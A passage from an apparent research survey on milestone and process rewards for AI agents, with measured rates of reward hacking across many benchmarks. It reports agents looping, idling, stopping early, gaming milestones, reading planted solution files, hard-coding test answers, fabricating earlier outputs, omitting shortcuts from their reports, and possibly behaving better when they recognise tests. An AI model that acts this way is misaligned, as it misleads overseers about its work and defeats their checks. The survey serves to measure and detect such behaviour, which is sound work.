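| Final check | Stage | Ordinary step | Step that breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Passed | 1.5 | −1 |
| Passed | Failed | 0.5 | −1 |
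| Failed | Passed | −0.8 | −1 |
| Failed | Failed | −1.2 | −1.2 |

An ordinary step in a successful attempt always earns more than any step in a failed one. The stage rewards and penalties apply only in groups where no attempt passes or at least 75% do. Final results in these groups differ little or not at all, so they provide a weaker signal. In all other groups, each step earns only α.

The step rules are meant to stop an agent from fooling the judge, for instance by rerunning one test to appear persistent. They penalise the third identical command in a row, and any command repeated within a stage when the agent has changed nothing in between. They also penalise commands that only wait or exit, commands and scripts that only print fixed text, and any step other than the last that takes no action. The rules never give a positive reward, so they add no new reward for the agent to game.

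An agent could evade penalties for looping or idling by changing a comment between two runs of the same test. They can also punish sensible behaviour, such as waiting for a slow server to start.

The table also shows that, in a failed attempt, a repeated command that helps convince the judge earns −1, while ordinary work in a stage that fails earns −1.2. The penalty reduces the gain from fooling the judge but doesn't remove it. The small weight of 0.2 doesn't help much here either, because this method also divides by the spread of the rewards.

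In the ablation, a 9-billion-parameter agent showed more of this gaming when trained without the step penalties. Its repeated commands rose 66.8% above their level in the original model, whereas they almost disappeared when the penalties were used. It also made 18.7% more tool calls than the agent trained with penalties. After 30 training steps, it solved 49.4% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.0% for the agent trained with penalties.

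The original model had solved 44.0%. Without the penalties, the agent became better at fixing bugs but also repeated itself far more. Its success rate alone would not have revealed the increase in repetition.

*Lean4AgenticRL* attributes the repetition to the agent learning to fool the judge. This is plausible, but the penalties would suppress repeated commands whatever their cause. A run with neither the stage rewards nor the penalties would show whether the stage rewards produced the repetition. The count also covers only patterns the rules recognise, so it would miss better disguised ones. The ablations don't test the limit of 0.5 or the rule about pass rates separately.

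A separate review of 5,912 stage rewards found errors in 4.8%, often because the judge had only part of a long record. That rate could rise with further training, as it could for any check that sometimes passes by accident. But the agent has no direct incentive to plan easy stages, because the text of the plan is rewarded only for the final result.

### The designs compared

The table lists what each design's formulas imply for the four behaviours, assuming the final check is sound. None of the designs penalises stopping early in itself, so a designer who uses one would still need a rule for how attempts end.

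| Design | Looping | Idling | Stopping early | Milestone gaming | Behaviour measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verma's gate | Earns nothing if the answer is wrong, but costs nothing either | Earns nothing | Earns only what a guess earns | Pays only with an answer that is at least partly correct | Described without rates |
| Ranked failures, Wu and colleagues | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge | Earns less than any success | Earns less than any success, but can beat an honest failure | Duplicate commands unchanged |
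| ADMIRE, Zheng and colleagues | Each milestone pays once | Can pay in failed attempts | Keeps partial credit | Pays if the action matches the text | Success rates |
| MiRA, Wang, Gooding and colleagues | Gains almost cancel | Earns nothing unless estimated progress rises | Keeps partial credit | Pays if the critic overrates progress | Fewer stuck attempts, more wrong endings |
| BEACON, Wang, Yan and colleagues | Loses, unless repeats count as new milestones | Loses on the way to a milestone | No direct effect | Quick fakes look efficient | Fewer attempts with milestones but no success |
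| MileGPO, Qian and colleagues | Loses in states seen only in failures | Loses in states seen only in failures | No direct effect | Pays only in states that also occur in a success | Success rates |
| *Lean4AgenticRL* | Exact repeats lose | Empty commands lose | Keeps a small stage credit | Pays if the judge is fooled | Repeated commands almost disappeared |

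## How can genuine progress be told from its imitations?

A step is genuine progress if it raises the chance that a given agent, continuing from there, completes the intended task. Researchers can test this by restoring the situation just before and just after the step, letting the agent continue several times from each, and comparing how often it succeeds. The result doesn't depend on how much credit the step earned or on what the agent wrote about it.

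The idea comes from work on mathematical reasoning. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, proposed that a process reward should measure how much a step changes the chance of a correct answer. If V(s) is the chance of success from state s, a step from s to s′ makes progress of

V(s′) − V(s).

Earlier automated process rewards typically used only V(s′), the chance of success after a step, so they also rewarded useless steps taken from a good position. When Setlur and colleagues trained a model with such a reward, it learned to begin its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". That step contributed nothing, but it earned reward because the problem was still solvable afterwards. A reward based on the change in the chance of success would have been about zero for that step.

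As in potential-based shaping, these changes in the chance of success add up to zero when the agent loops back to an earlier state. Over a whole attempt, they add up to the final result (1 for success, 0 for failure) minus the chance of success at the start.

*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to agents, whose steps are often neither correct nor incorrect. In its example, an agent that has to post a comment on a website first leaves the page to log in. This raises its chance of success, because it can't post without logging in, but a measure of how close the agent is to the comment box would count it as a step backwards.

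### Ten attempts before a milestone and ten after

Suppose the agent in the online shop has just passed the first milestone by writing a test that fails. The researchers restore the shop as it was before the test and let ten fresh attempts run to the end, then run ten more with the test in place. If three of the first ten attempts fix the double tax and seven of the second ten do, the estimated progress is 40 percentage points. If the test fails only because of a misspelt name, perhaps three in ten succeed with or without it. The bad test might also lower the success rate, because later attempts could waste time trying to make it pass.

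With only ten attempts from each point, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as three successes against seven about 9% of the time, even if the milestone made no difference. With 30 attempts from each point and the same success rates, that falls to about 0.2%. Smaller gains take far more attempts to detect reliably. A rise from 30% to 40% would take nearly 300 from each point.

Continuing from two points in the same attempt keeps the task's difficulty constant. It would take less compute to check whether attempts that reach the milestone succeed more often than attempts that don't. But an easy task makes both the milestone and final success more likely, so the two could be correlated even if the milestone contributed nothing.

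The researchers also have to decide how many steps each continuation may take. Suppose the agent used 20 of its 100 steps to reach the milestone. Giving every continuation 80 steps tests whether the agent improved its position. Giving 100 steps to continuations from before the milestone and 80 to those from after it tests whether the improvement was worth the steps used. An agent that idled for those 20 steps would show no progress on the first test and probably a loss on the second.

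Success must mean passing a held-out check. If it meant passing the shop's visible tests, an agent could raise its chance of success to 100% by rewriting those tests so that they always pass, without making any progress on the repair.

### Which agent continues

The result depends on the agent that continues. A very capable one might repair the shop from either starting point, and a very weak one from neither, so both would show no progress. Setlur and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that gets K tries and succeeds if any of them does. If a single try succeeds with probability q, K tries succeed with probability

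1 − (1 − q)^K.

Suppose a step raises the chance that a single try succeeds from 1% to 5%. With one try, the gain is only 4 percentage points, but with four tries the chance of success rises from about 4% to 19%. If the step instead raises the single-try chance from 30% to 50%, an agent with 32 tries would succeed almost every time both before and after the step, so the step would seem to do nothing. In the researchers' search experiments with a small model, four tries gave better guidance than two or 32.

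For training, Setlur and colleagues recommend measuring progress with a different model from the one being trained. If the model's own progress values are used, the average update is the same as when only the final answer is rewarded. Using another model's values raised accuracy by more than 6% over outcome rewards, and training needed only a fifth to a sixth as many samples. To diagnose an agent's behaviour, however, it makes more sense to let the same agent continue. Another agent might delete the misspelt test and start again, which would hide the damage the test does to the agent that wrote it.

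The continuing agent also needs all of the earlier progress, including any stored outside the code. In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) built a task in which part of the progress was in a database outside the code repository. They saved the whole machine partway through, then gave new agents five attempts from each of three starting points. No attempt succeeded from the original state or with only the saved code changes restored, but four of five succeeded with the whole machine restored. If they had restored only the code, they would have wrongly concluded that there had been no progress.

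Judging saved progress by a single attempt can also be misleading. In the one failure from the restored machine, the database was there, but the agent started the server and declared the task complete without making a remaining change to the database. The attempt failed because the agent stopped early, not because the saved progress was worthless.

A new agent also lacks what its predecessor had worked out. In one case that Graviet and Shah inspected, an agent that took over a half-finished task used about 190,000 tokens, while a successful attempt from scratch used about 90,000. If the shop's agent has found why the tax is added twice but has not yet changed any code, that progress exists only in its record. Researchers can give the new agent that record, but they then also pass on any false claims in it.

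### What happened on real coding tasks

Shen, Tang and colleagues ran this kind of test on 47 failed attempts to fix software bugs in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026). They restored each attempt at many points and let the agent continue with its full record and the steps it had left. They repeated this at least eight times from most points and up to 32 times from the most important ones, for an average of 331 continuations per attempt.

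They also had to rebuild the machine exactly. This failed for about a quarter of the attempts they tried to replay, because the programs printed values that changed from run to run. In other settings, researchers can't return to an earlier state at all. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, point out that an agent can't unsend an email, and *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) makes the same objection for robots.

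Even 331 continuations often don't identify the step that did the most damage. In simulations on curves fitted to the real data, Shen and colleagues' procedure found the exact step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. In 30 of the 47 attempts, the chance of success fell over several steps, so no single step caused the failure. The point after which the agent had almost no chance of recovering was easier to find, and they located it in all 47 attempts.

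The largest loss usually came a little over a quarter of the way through. In most cases the agent had only read something at that step, but from then on it worked from a wrong diagnosis. A reader of the log would see nothing unusual there.

The researchers also asked four OpenAI models to read each attempt and mark the first mistake. At 66% of the marked steps, the measured chance of success did not fall. Some of those steps may still have been harmful. With 16 continuations on each side of a step, a real fall from 50% to 40% would go unnoticed about a third of the time. More than a quarter of the marks came after the attempt was already lost, when the chance of success had little room to fall. A step can also be a mistake without lowering the chance of success much, if the agent would probably have corrected it.

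But the marks were a poor guide to when to restart the agent. Two of the four models also marked a mistake in eight of ten successful attempts. In calculations based on the measured chances of success, restarting where a fresh start was clearly better than continuing raised expected success from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the models' marks lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points. The researchers then ran 240 real restarts from the points they had chosen, and 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing.

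### Cheaper ways to estimate progress

One way to save money is to test only a few steps, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) do in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* when training agents to fix bugs. At up to four steps in an attempt, they restore the earlier state, make the agent take a different action and let it continue once. The original step gets a reward of 1 if only the original attempt succeeds, −1 if only the alternative does, and 0 if both succeed or both fail.

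A single comparison is very noisy, but training averages over thousands of them. The agent solved 41.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, while standard GRPO reached 36.7% with the same running time and hardware. But the method needed 321 GPU-hours, compared with 188 for a standard run with the same number of ordinary attempts. Li and colleagues also had to exclude tasks that didn't behave the same way when repeated.

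Replays can also test an explanation of a failure. *ReplayRCA* (2026) asks a model to name the step where an attempt went wrong and to supply a better action. It then resets the environment to just before that step, substitutes the action and counts how many replays succeed. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) argues for the same kind of intervention, because even the best method on one benchmark named the responsible step correctly only about 14% of the time.

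Other methods don't use continuations. *Orchard* (2026) has a model read a failed attempt and estimate the chance of success at each step. The instructions state that the attempt failed, that the estimate must drop at the critical mistake and that the last value should be below 0.2. The curve will therefore show a collapse whether or not there was one, so it isn't independent evidence of where progress stopped.

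Oh and colleagues compare the agent with the version of the model from before reinforcement learning. Their score for an action a in state s is

β × log(π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)),

where π is the trained policy, π₀ is the earlier one and β is a constant. If training raised an action's probability from 10% to 30%, the action gets a positive score. They prove that, for a fully optimised policy, this equals how much better the action is than the policy's average. In their tests it predicted success and failure better than reward models trained for the purpose.

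But "better" here means better at earning the reward used in training. If training had rewarded the shop's agent for rewriting the same test, it would have made rewriting more likely, and the rewriting would count as progress under this score. The method can therefore find ordinary mistakes, but not habits that training rewarded.

Signs of activity are the easiest measure to collect and probably the least reliable. In another experiment, Graviet and Shah saved promising states during failed attempts and sent new agents back to them. Their program chose these states using signals such as file edits and test runs, and early versions also gave weight to software installs and claims of being finished. Returning to saved states solved 6 of 25 attempts, while starting from scratch with the same total budget solved 17. The poor choice of states was only one cause. Each new agent also had a smaller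 budget and had to work out what the earlier agents had done.

### A test for each behaviour

Some imitations of progress have a weakness that a single cheap check can reveal. The table lists one for each behaviour.

| Behaviour | What the log shows | What the score shows | What would be true if the progress were real | Cheapest test | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looping | The same actions recur | Credit rises with each round | Each round changes the task's state or brings new information | Compare the files and outputs after two successive rounds | The agent is retesting changed code, or hasn't noticed that its edit worked |
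| Idling | The agent reads, waits or asks questions and changes nothing | The score holds steady or rises, while failed work would lower it | Later steps use what the agent learned | Cut the idle stretch from the agent's record and see whether it succeeds as often | The agent is stuck, or the task needs careful reading |
| Premature stopping | The agent claims to be finished with budget left | The attempt gets most or all of the credit for a finished task | The work passes a held-out check | Run that check, then let the agent continue from where it stopped | The rest is impossible or forbidden, or the agent lost track of a requirement |
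| Milestone gaming | The check passes after little relevant work | Milestone credit rises but final success doesn't | Attempts that continue from the milestone succeed more often | Change what the check is supposed to depend on and see whether its result changes | The agent made an honest mistake |

To detect milestone gaming in the shop, the designer can run the agent's new test on a correct repair. A test that reproduces the double tax will pass, but one with a misspelt name will still fail. This takes one run instead of 20 continuations, but it requires a correct repair, which the designers of training tasks often have.

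Researchers can test whether an agent is idling when it reads files by cutting those steps from its record and checking whether it succeeds just as often without them. If it does, the reading was useless. The test works because reading a file doesn't change the machine, so any progress must be in what the agent learned, and cutting the steps removes that knowledge. The test doesn't show whether the agent was protecting its score or was merely stuck.

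Stopping needs a slightly different comparison because there is no later step to continue from. Suppose the shop's agent stops with 40 steps left and its repair fails the held-out check. If it completes the repair in six of ten continuations from that point, it gave up a 60% chance of success. If it fails in all ten, stopping didn't reduce its chance of success, although its claim to be finished was still false.

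These tests can show that progress was false, but not that the agent was manipulating the evaluation. The audit of Occamy required evidence of manipulation before confirming a case. A misspelt name in a test, for example, may just be a typing error, though the milestone is worthless whether or not the agent misspelt it deliberately.

### When the evidence isn't in the transcript

Many developers have a second model read the agent's work and judge whether the agent has made progress. Park and Choi tested how well this works when success depends on something the second model can't read. Their agent edited a website's landing page, marketing text and sign-up steps to get more people to sign up. In each run, it proposed six changes, one after another. An evaluator accepted or rejected each one, and the system undid the rejected changes.

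A program simulated the visitors. It calculated how many of a fixed group would sign up, based on four properties of the site: whether it had a clear sign-up button or link, the size of the page, the number of steps and the length of the text. It used the same random numbers for every change within a run, so a rise or fall in sign-ups could not be due to luck. The agent had no access to the program or its results.

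Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding which changes to keep:

- The agent's own report. The system accepted any real edit that came with a reason.
- A stronger model acting as judge. It read the agent's summary, the complete files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions told it to reject changes without good evidence and warned that decorative additions could drive visitors away.
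- The simulated sign-ups. The system accepted a change only if the number rose.

Each arrangement had 18 changes across three runs, for a total of 54 changes. The site started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups. The agent called every change an improvement, but 56% brought no gain.

| Who decided | Changes accepted per run | Accepted changes with no gain | Real improvements rejected | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
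|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 6.0 | 56% | 0% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| The judge | 3.0 | 44% | 38% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulated sign-ups | 2.7 | 0% by definition | 0% by definition | 113.0 | 113.0 |

In one run with the agent's own report, the agent recorded six changes in a row as improvements. The first three removed unnecessary steps and made the page clearer, and sign-ups rose from 33 to 104. The next three added a claim about other users, an email field and a customer's testimonial. All three sounded like standard marketing advice, but each one lowered sign-ups, which ended at 91.

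The judge was stricter, but it accepted some useless changes and rejected some useful ones. All the useless changes it accepted lowered sign-ups. It accepted a redesigned page header with a list of benefits as a clean change, and sign-ups fell by 23. It rejected two rewrites over possible broken links, though they would have raised sign-ups by 15 and 16. It could work out page size and text length from the files, but not how visitors would respond to them.

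The percentages are based on only 18 changes. The judge accepted four of ten regressions and rejected three of eight improvements. If it had accepted nine of the 18 changes at random, it would have done at least this well about a third of the time, so the experiment can't establish whether the judge was somewhat better than guessing. Still, a strong model with detailed instructions misjudged seven of the 18 changes.

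A second task tested whether the judge was simply incompetent. The agent had to meet five requirements that anyone could check in the files, such as including an email field, having exactly three sign-up steps and using 40 to 80 words of text. The share of accepted changes that brought no gain fell from 44% to 0% with the same judge, and the judge accepted every change that met more of the requirements. When changes were accepted on the basis of the agent's own report, half of them still brought no gain.

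The judge's success on this task depended on the information it received as well as its reasoning ability. In an earlier version of the experiment, it received shortened files without the exact changes. About 17% of the changes it accepted in that version brought no gain, because it treated a page that already met the requirements as evidence that the change had improved it.

Park and Choi also checked whether the outside measurement helped by giving the agent useful numbers. In three further runs, the agent learned only whether the system had accepted each change. The site ended with 110.0 sign-ups on average, close to the 113.0 it reached when the agent saw the numbers. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from rejecting harmful changes.

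This was a pilot with one agent, one judge and three runs per arrangement. The size of the gap depends on how the visitors were simulated, because a program that rewarded testimonials would have made the agent's later changes look good. Real sign-ups are also noisy and arrive late, so a rule that accepts a change only if sign-ups rise immediately would sometimes reject a good one. Park and Choi preregistered their hypotheses but later changed their definition of an error. The original definition counted only accepted changes with exactly zero effect, and under it no arrangement made an error on the sign-up task.

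The pilot suggests that a better judge helps only when the evidence is in what it can read. The judge that Wu and colleagues use to rank failed bug fixes has better evidence, because it sees the agent's commands, their results and a correct repair. They also remove the agent's reasoning from the record, so the judge has to rely on what the agent did. For the sign-up page, a developer would do better to give the judge measurements from earlier changes than to replace it with a stronger model.

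Outside measurements can also miss part of the task. In one run, the agent proposed removing the email confirmation step. The judge rejected this because it would attract unverified sign-ups, but the simulation counted seven more sign-ups. Park and Choi count the change as one of the three real improvements that the judge wrongly rejected, but a website owner who wanted real users might well have agreed with the judge.

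## How often do current agents do these things?

Rerunning an agent from many points in each attempt takes too much computation for a survey of many models, so larger studies use methods that need less. Some have a language model read the records and label what went wrong, some compare scores on visible and held-out tests, and others plant a shortcut and log which agents take it. These methods count different things, so their rates can't be compared directly.

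### Early stops and repetition on long software projects

The most detailed figures for long tasks come from SWE-Marathon, a benchmark that Desai and colleagues published in June 2026. Its 20 projects include rewriting large programs in another language and building working copies of products such as Slack. The researchers tested nine models in 13 combinations of a model and the program that runs it. Each combination attempted every project five times, making 1,300 attempts in all, and no combination passed more than 30% of its attempts.

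The researchers had GPT-5.5 read 746 failed attempts from ten of the projects to find out why they failed. They excluded 220 because the software had crashed before the agent acted or the cause was unclear. The causes of the other 526 failures were as follows.

| Main cause of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The submitted work was wrong | 41.6% |
| The agent ran out of time | 31.4% |
| Reward hacking | 15.4% |
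| The agent stopped too early | 7.6% |
| The agent's own tests were inadequate | 4.0% |

Each attempt has only one label, and any sign of cheating overrides the others, so an agent that tampered with a check and then quit with hours left counts only as a reward hacker. Early stopping ranks below wrong work and inadequate tests too, so the 7.6% probably misses many early stops, though it includes the compiler submitted with 778 of 780 tests passing. GPT-5.5 also recorded signs of early termination separately, so the overlap between early stopping and the other labels could be counted.

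Running out of time ranks last. This category doesn't measure how often agents idle, because it includes both agents that were still making progress and agents stuck in a loop.

The mix of failures depended on both the model and the program running it. With OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5.5 stopped early in 15% of its failures and reward hacked in 24%. With Terminus 2, the same model reward hacked in 57% of its failures (24 of 42). With Claude Code, none of Claude Opus 4.7's failures involved reward hacking, but inadequate testing accounted for 20% of them. These groups are small, and GPT-5.5 labelled its own attempts as well as the other models'. Desai and colleagues didn't check whether another model would have assigned the same labels.

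Repetition was common. Between 4% (Claude Code) and 32% (Terminus 2) of tool calls exactly repeated an earlier call in the same attempt. Agents rarely retried a failed command word for word. More often they reread a file or made an edit that changed nothing, and such wasted calls made up 6% to 18% of the total. The run of 877 identical calls was extreme, but most of the programs had runs of ten or more.

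Attempts with longer runs of identical calls passed less often. With Claude Code, the pass rate fell from 41.9% for attempts with the shortest runs to 3.2% for those with the longest. With two other programs it fell from just over 10% to zero, and with the remaining two it didn't fall steadily.

This doesn't show that repetition makes agents fail, because a hard project could cause both the repetition and the failure. Comparing attempts within each project would be fairer. Desai and colleagues did this for the amount of text an attempt used and found a small difference. The fifth of attempts that used the least text passed 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%. They don't report the same comparison for repeated calls.

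Little of this repetition is likely to be looping for credit, because SWE-Marathon grades the work once, in its final state, and repeating a step earns nothing. Agents could still have picked up the habit in earlier training.

### Attempts to exploit the checks

Desai and colleagues also audited all 1,300 attempts for cheating. A language model gave each attempt a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 meant that the agent had taken a first step towards an exploit, such as probing the checks for weaknesses, and 0.85 meant that it had submitted work containing a deliberate bypass. Of the attempts, 13.8% scored 0.3 or higher and 10.2% scored 0.85 or higher. None of the 132 submitted bypasses earned any reward.

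Models differed in how often they tried an exploit and how often they submitted one. GPT-5.5 took a suspicious step in 57 of 200 attempts and submitted a bypass in 52. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a bypass in 44 of 200 attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 took a suspicious step in 9 of 100 attempts but submitted only one bypass, and Claude Opus 4.7 submitted one bypass in 200 attempts.

The zero success rate covers only the exploits that the audit found. The audit would have missed an agent that tuned its code to the visible tests without leaving obvious signs, so all of these rates are lower bounds.

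The exploits also failed partly because the benchmark gives no partial credit. Desai and colleagues calculated their own partial scores, usually the share of tests passed, and found that an attempt caught cheating could still score high. If a developer had used those scores as a training reward, some of the failed exploits would have been rewarded. Exploit attempts also used only 5% to 45% as much text as honest attempts at the same project.

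### Does a longer task make matters worse?

*SpecBench*, published in May 2026, has 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to a complete operating system. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features that the instructions already require. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, while a held-out test does both in the same query.

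Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. *SpecBench* estimated that the 90th percentile of the gap between visible and held-out scores, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rises by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code. The line behind this estimate fits loosely (R² = 0.21), partly because some small programs have features that interact in difficult ways.

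Giving agents more time didn't close the gap. *SpecBench* let them revise their programs over many rounds and measured the gap after each, and in several set-ups the worst gaps grew. The extra rounds gave agents more chances to fix the program but also to fit it to the visible tests.

The gap includes both exploits and weak code. In one extreme case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that recognised the test programs and looked up their expected results. In more ordinary cases, each feature worked on its own but didn't share data with the others.

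*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) counted actions instead. The benchmark gives agents office-style technical tasks, such as cleaning data or searching logs, where they can come across shortcuts. It logs every command, and fixed rules flag the ones that exploit the evaluation. Some tasks are linked in chains of up to seven, with each task needing the results of the one before.

Agents rarely exploited anything in chains of one or two tasks. The rate rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. Part of the rise is simple arithmetic, because a chain counts as exploited if it contains at least one exploit. If each task carries the same risk h, the chance for a chain of n tasks is

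1 − (1 − h)^n.

If h is 1%, that gives 2.0% for two tasks, 4.9% for five and 6.8% for seven, even though the agent is no more likely to cheat in the last task than in the first.

A constant risk wouldn't produce a jump at length five, though. Thaman's explanation is that the agent can check its own work in the first four tasks, while the fifth is the first one graded on data it can't see. The missing feedback would then matter more than the length. Chains of much simpler tasks, such as checking dates, showed a similar pattern at a lower rate (2.3% at length five, compared with 8.1% for the harder chains). Thaman doesn't describe a switch to hidden data in those chains, so length may also have some effect.

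The evidence for the jump is weak. Thaman ran five chains per model at each length, or 65 across all 13 models, so 8.1% is about five chains.

### Does a more capable model make matters worse?

*SpecBench* found smaller gaps in more capable models, as measured by MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base and found that the one with more reinforcement learning used exploits more often. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning straight from the base model, used them in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on imitating examples.

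The gap was similar in all four kinds of task and is too large to be due to chance. But the two models differ in their whole later training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Thaman also found that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic exploited more when they were trained more heavily for reasoning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* also reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the exploit rate.

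Ability alone doesn't explain why exploit rates differ in Thaman's results. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks and exploited none, while OpenAI's o3 completed 87.9% and exploited 11.8%.

The two findings are compatible because a model's rate of cheating depends both on how often it can't do the work honestly and on how often it then takes a shortcut. Suppose a weaker model can't honestly complete 60% of its tasks and cheats on 10% of those, while a stronger model, trained harder on rewards, can't honestly complete 20% and cheats on 50% of those. A log of exploits would show cheating on 6% of the weaker model's tasks and 10% of the stronger one's. Held-out tests would find unfinished work in 60% of the weaker model's tasks and 20% of the stronger one's. Greater ability shrinks the gap that *SpecBench* measures, even when the model is more likely to cheat on tasks it can't complete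 honestly.

Thaman also ran harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same shortcuts. Solving a task without a shortcut took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, and all 13 models used the shortcuts more often. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It rose from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, but an increase that small in one model could be chance.

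A more capable model may cheat less on the same tasks because they are easier for it. But developers tend to give better models harder work, which could push the rate of cheating back up.

### Planted shortcuts

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (August 2026) measured cheating without relying on a judge in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. They took 89 command-line tasks and added a folder containing the reference solution and the grader's tests. A monitor recorded any access to those files. They tested five agents with different instructions. The table gives the share of attempts in which the agent opened or used the planted files.

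| Agent | No instruction | Warned to avoid an unspecified exploit | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The first column is hard to interpret. According to the paper, a note in the folder indicates that agents shouldn't explore it, but the note's published text only describes the files. An agent without any other instruction might reasonably have treated them as reference material. In one such attempt, Claude Opus 5 copied the solution's logic, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without it.

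The second column is better evidence, because the agents had been warned that an unintended route might exist and told to avoid it. It also matches real conditions more closely, since a designer who knew about a weakness would normally remove it. Agents given this warning hacked more on tasks that took longer to solve.

Half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of the attempt, so agents often took the shortcut without a long honest effort first. This may be because the folder was in the agent's working directory, and agents usually look around at the start. Agents would exploit weaknesses that take hours to find later in the attempt. In the case Desai and colleagues consider their most sophisticated, the agent did substantial honest work and planned its exploit around step 1,500.

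*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether one hack leads to another. Three models played the word-guessing game Wordle ten times in a row, remembering the earlier games. The answer to each game was in a hidden file. Models often played several games before opening the file, but once they had, they almost always opened it again.

The experiment had 20 sequences per model and only one game, and two other models never opened the file. A model that has found the answer once knows where to look next time, so experience may explain the repetition as well as a change in willingness does. Moving the file after each game would help separate these explanations. Either way, the result is bad for an agent on a long task, since one early discovery can affect everything that follows.

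### The newest models

The most recent rates come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* by Gray Swan, an AI security company. It tests agents in 25 scenarios based on ordinary work and reports the average share of runs in which they cheat. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and the related GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

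TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the models tested, and that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 4.1%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Gray Swan argues that the rate should be very close to zero, because agents meet such opportunities many times a day. If an agent has a 0.8% chance of cheating each time and meets 100 independent opportunities, the chance that it cheats at least once is

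1 − 0.992^100 = 55%.

At a rate of 4.1%, the chance is 98%. If agents that cheat once become more likely to cheat again, as in the Wordle games, fewer agents would cheat, but those that did would cheat more often.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, reports much higher rates. Its benchmark, *CheatBench* (2026), plants opportunities to cheat in ten kinds of work, including mathematics and coding. In October, IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Gemini and DeepSeek models were at 75% and Grok at 78%.

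Claude Opus 5.5 cheats 11% of the time on one benchmark and 4.1% on the other. Differences in the scenarios or in how cheating is counted could explain the gap. *CheatBench* includes sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, in its average. It also counts a software task as cheated if the model cheated in any recorded attempt. If a model cheats in 4.1% of attempts and makes five independent attempts at each task, it would cheat at least once on about 19% of tasks.

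### Why the rates disagree

Both the cheating rates and the ranking of the models change between benchmarks. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni ran four of the models from their study on two other benchmarks. In ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and an agent can pass only by cheating, all four cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks. In EvilGenie, a set of programming tasks, they cheated on at most 2%. GLM-5.2 had cheated most with the planted files but cheated least on ImpossibleBench.

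MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a similar contrast. The evaluation group METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs. The model's successor, Opus 4.7, took a suspicious step in only 5% of attempts on SWE-Marathon. Some of the difference may come from the change of model, but the tasks and their safeguards also differ.

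Safeguards can lower the exploit rate without changing the model. Thaman restricted access to files the agents didn't need, protected the grader and verified individual steps. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the agents completed almost as many tasks as before.

The wording of a task matters too. Minh Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra is told it is being tested on "your ability" to play chess. A chess engine was available, and Astra used it in all 20 games without mentioning it in its final reports. When Hoang added a definition of ability as what the model can work out by its own reasoning, Astra didn't use the engine in any of five further games.

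This suggests that Astra could follow the rule once it was clear. It doesn't excuse the earlier reports, because a player who believed the engine was allowed would have had no reason to leave it out of them.

Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. OpenAI's system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. If GPT-6.2 Astra recognised Gray Swan's scenarios as tests, its rate in ordinary work could be higher than 0.8%. *CheatBench* also cautions that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities planted for it.

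### Behaviours that few studies count

Most of these rates count shortcuts and tampering. They are much less informative about looping for credit, idling or milestone gaming, because most of the benchmarks have no milestone rewards, so agents have no partial credit to collect more than once.

The closest figure for milestone gaming comes from Thaman, where agents skipped required work in 31% of exploit cases, making it the most common kind of exploit. For instance, they invented the output of an earlier step or falsely marked it as complete. In the online shop, an agent might submit a made-up test result to reach the next stage. But the category also includes skipped checks that wouldn't earn milestone credit, and the benchmark didn't reward each step separately.

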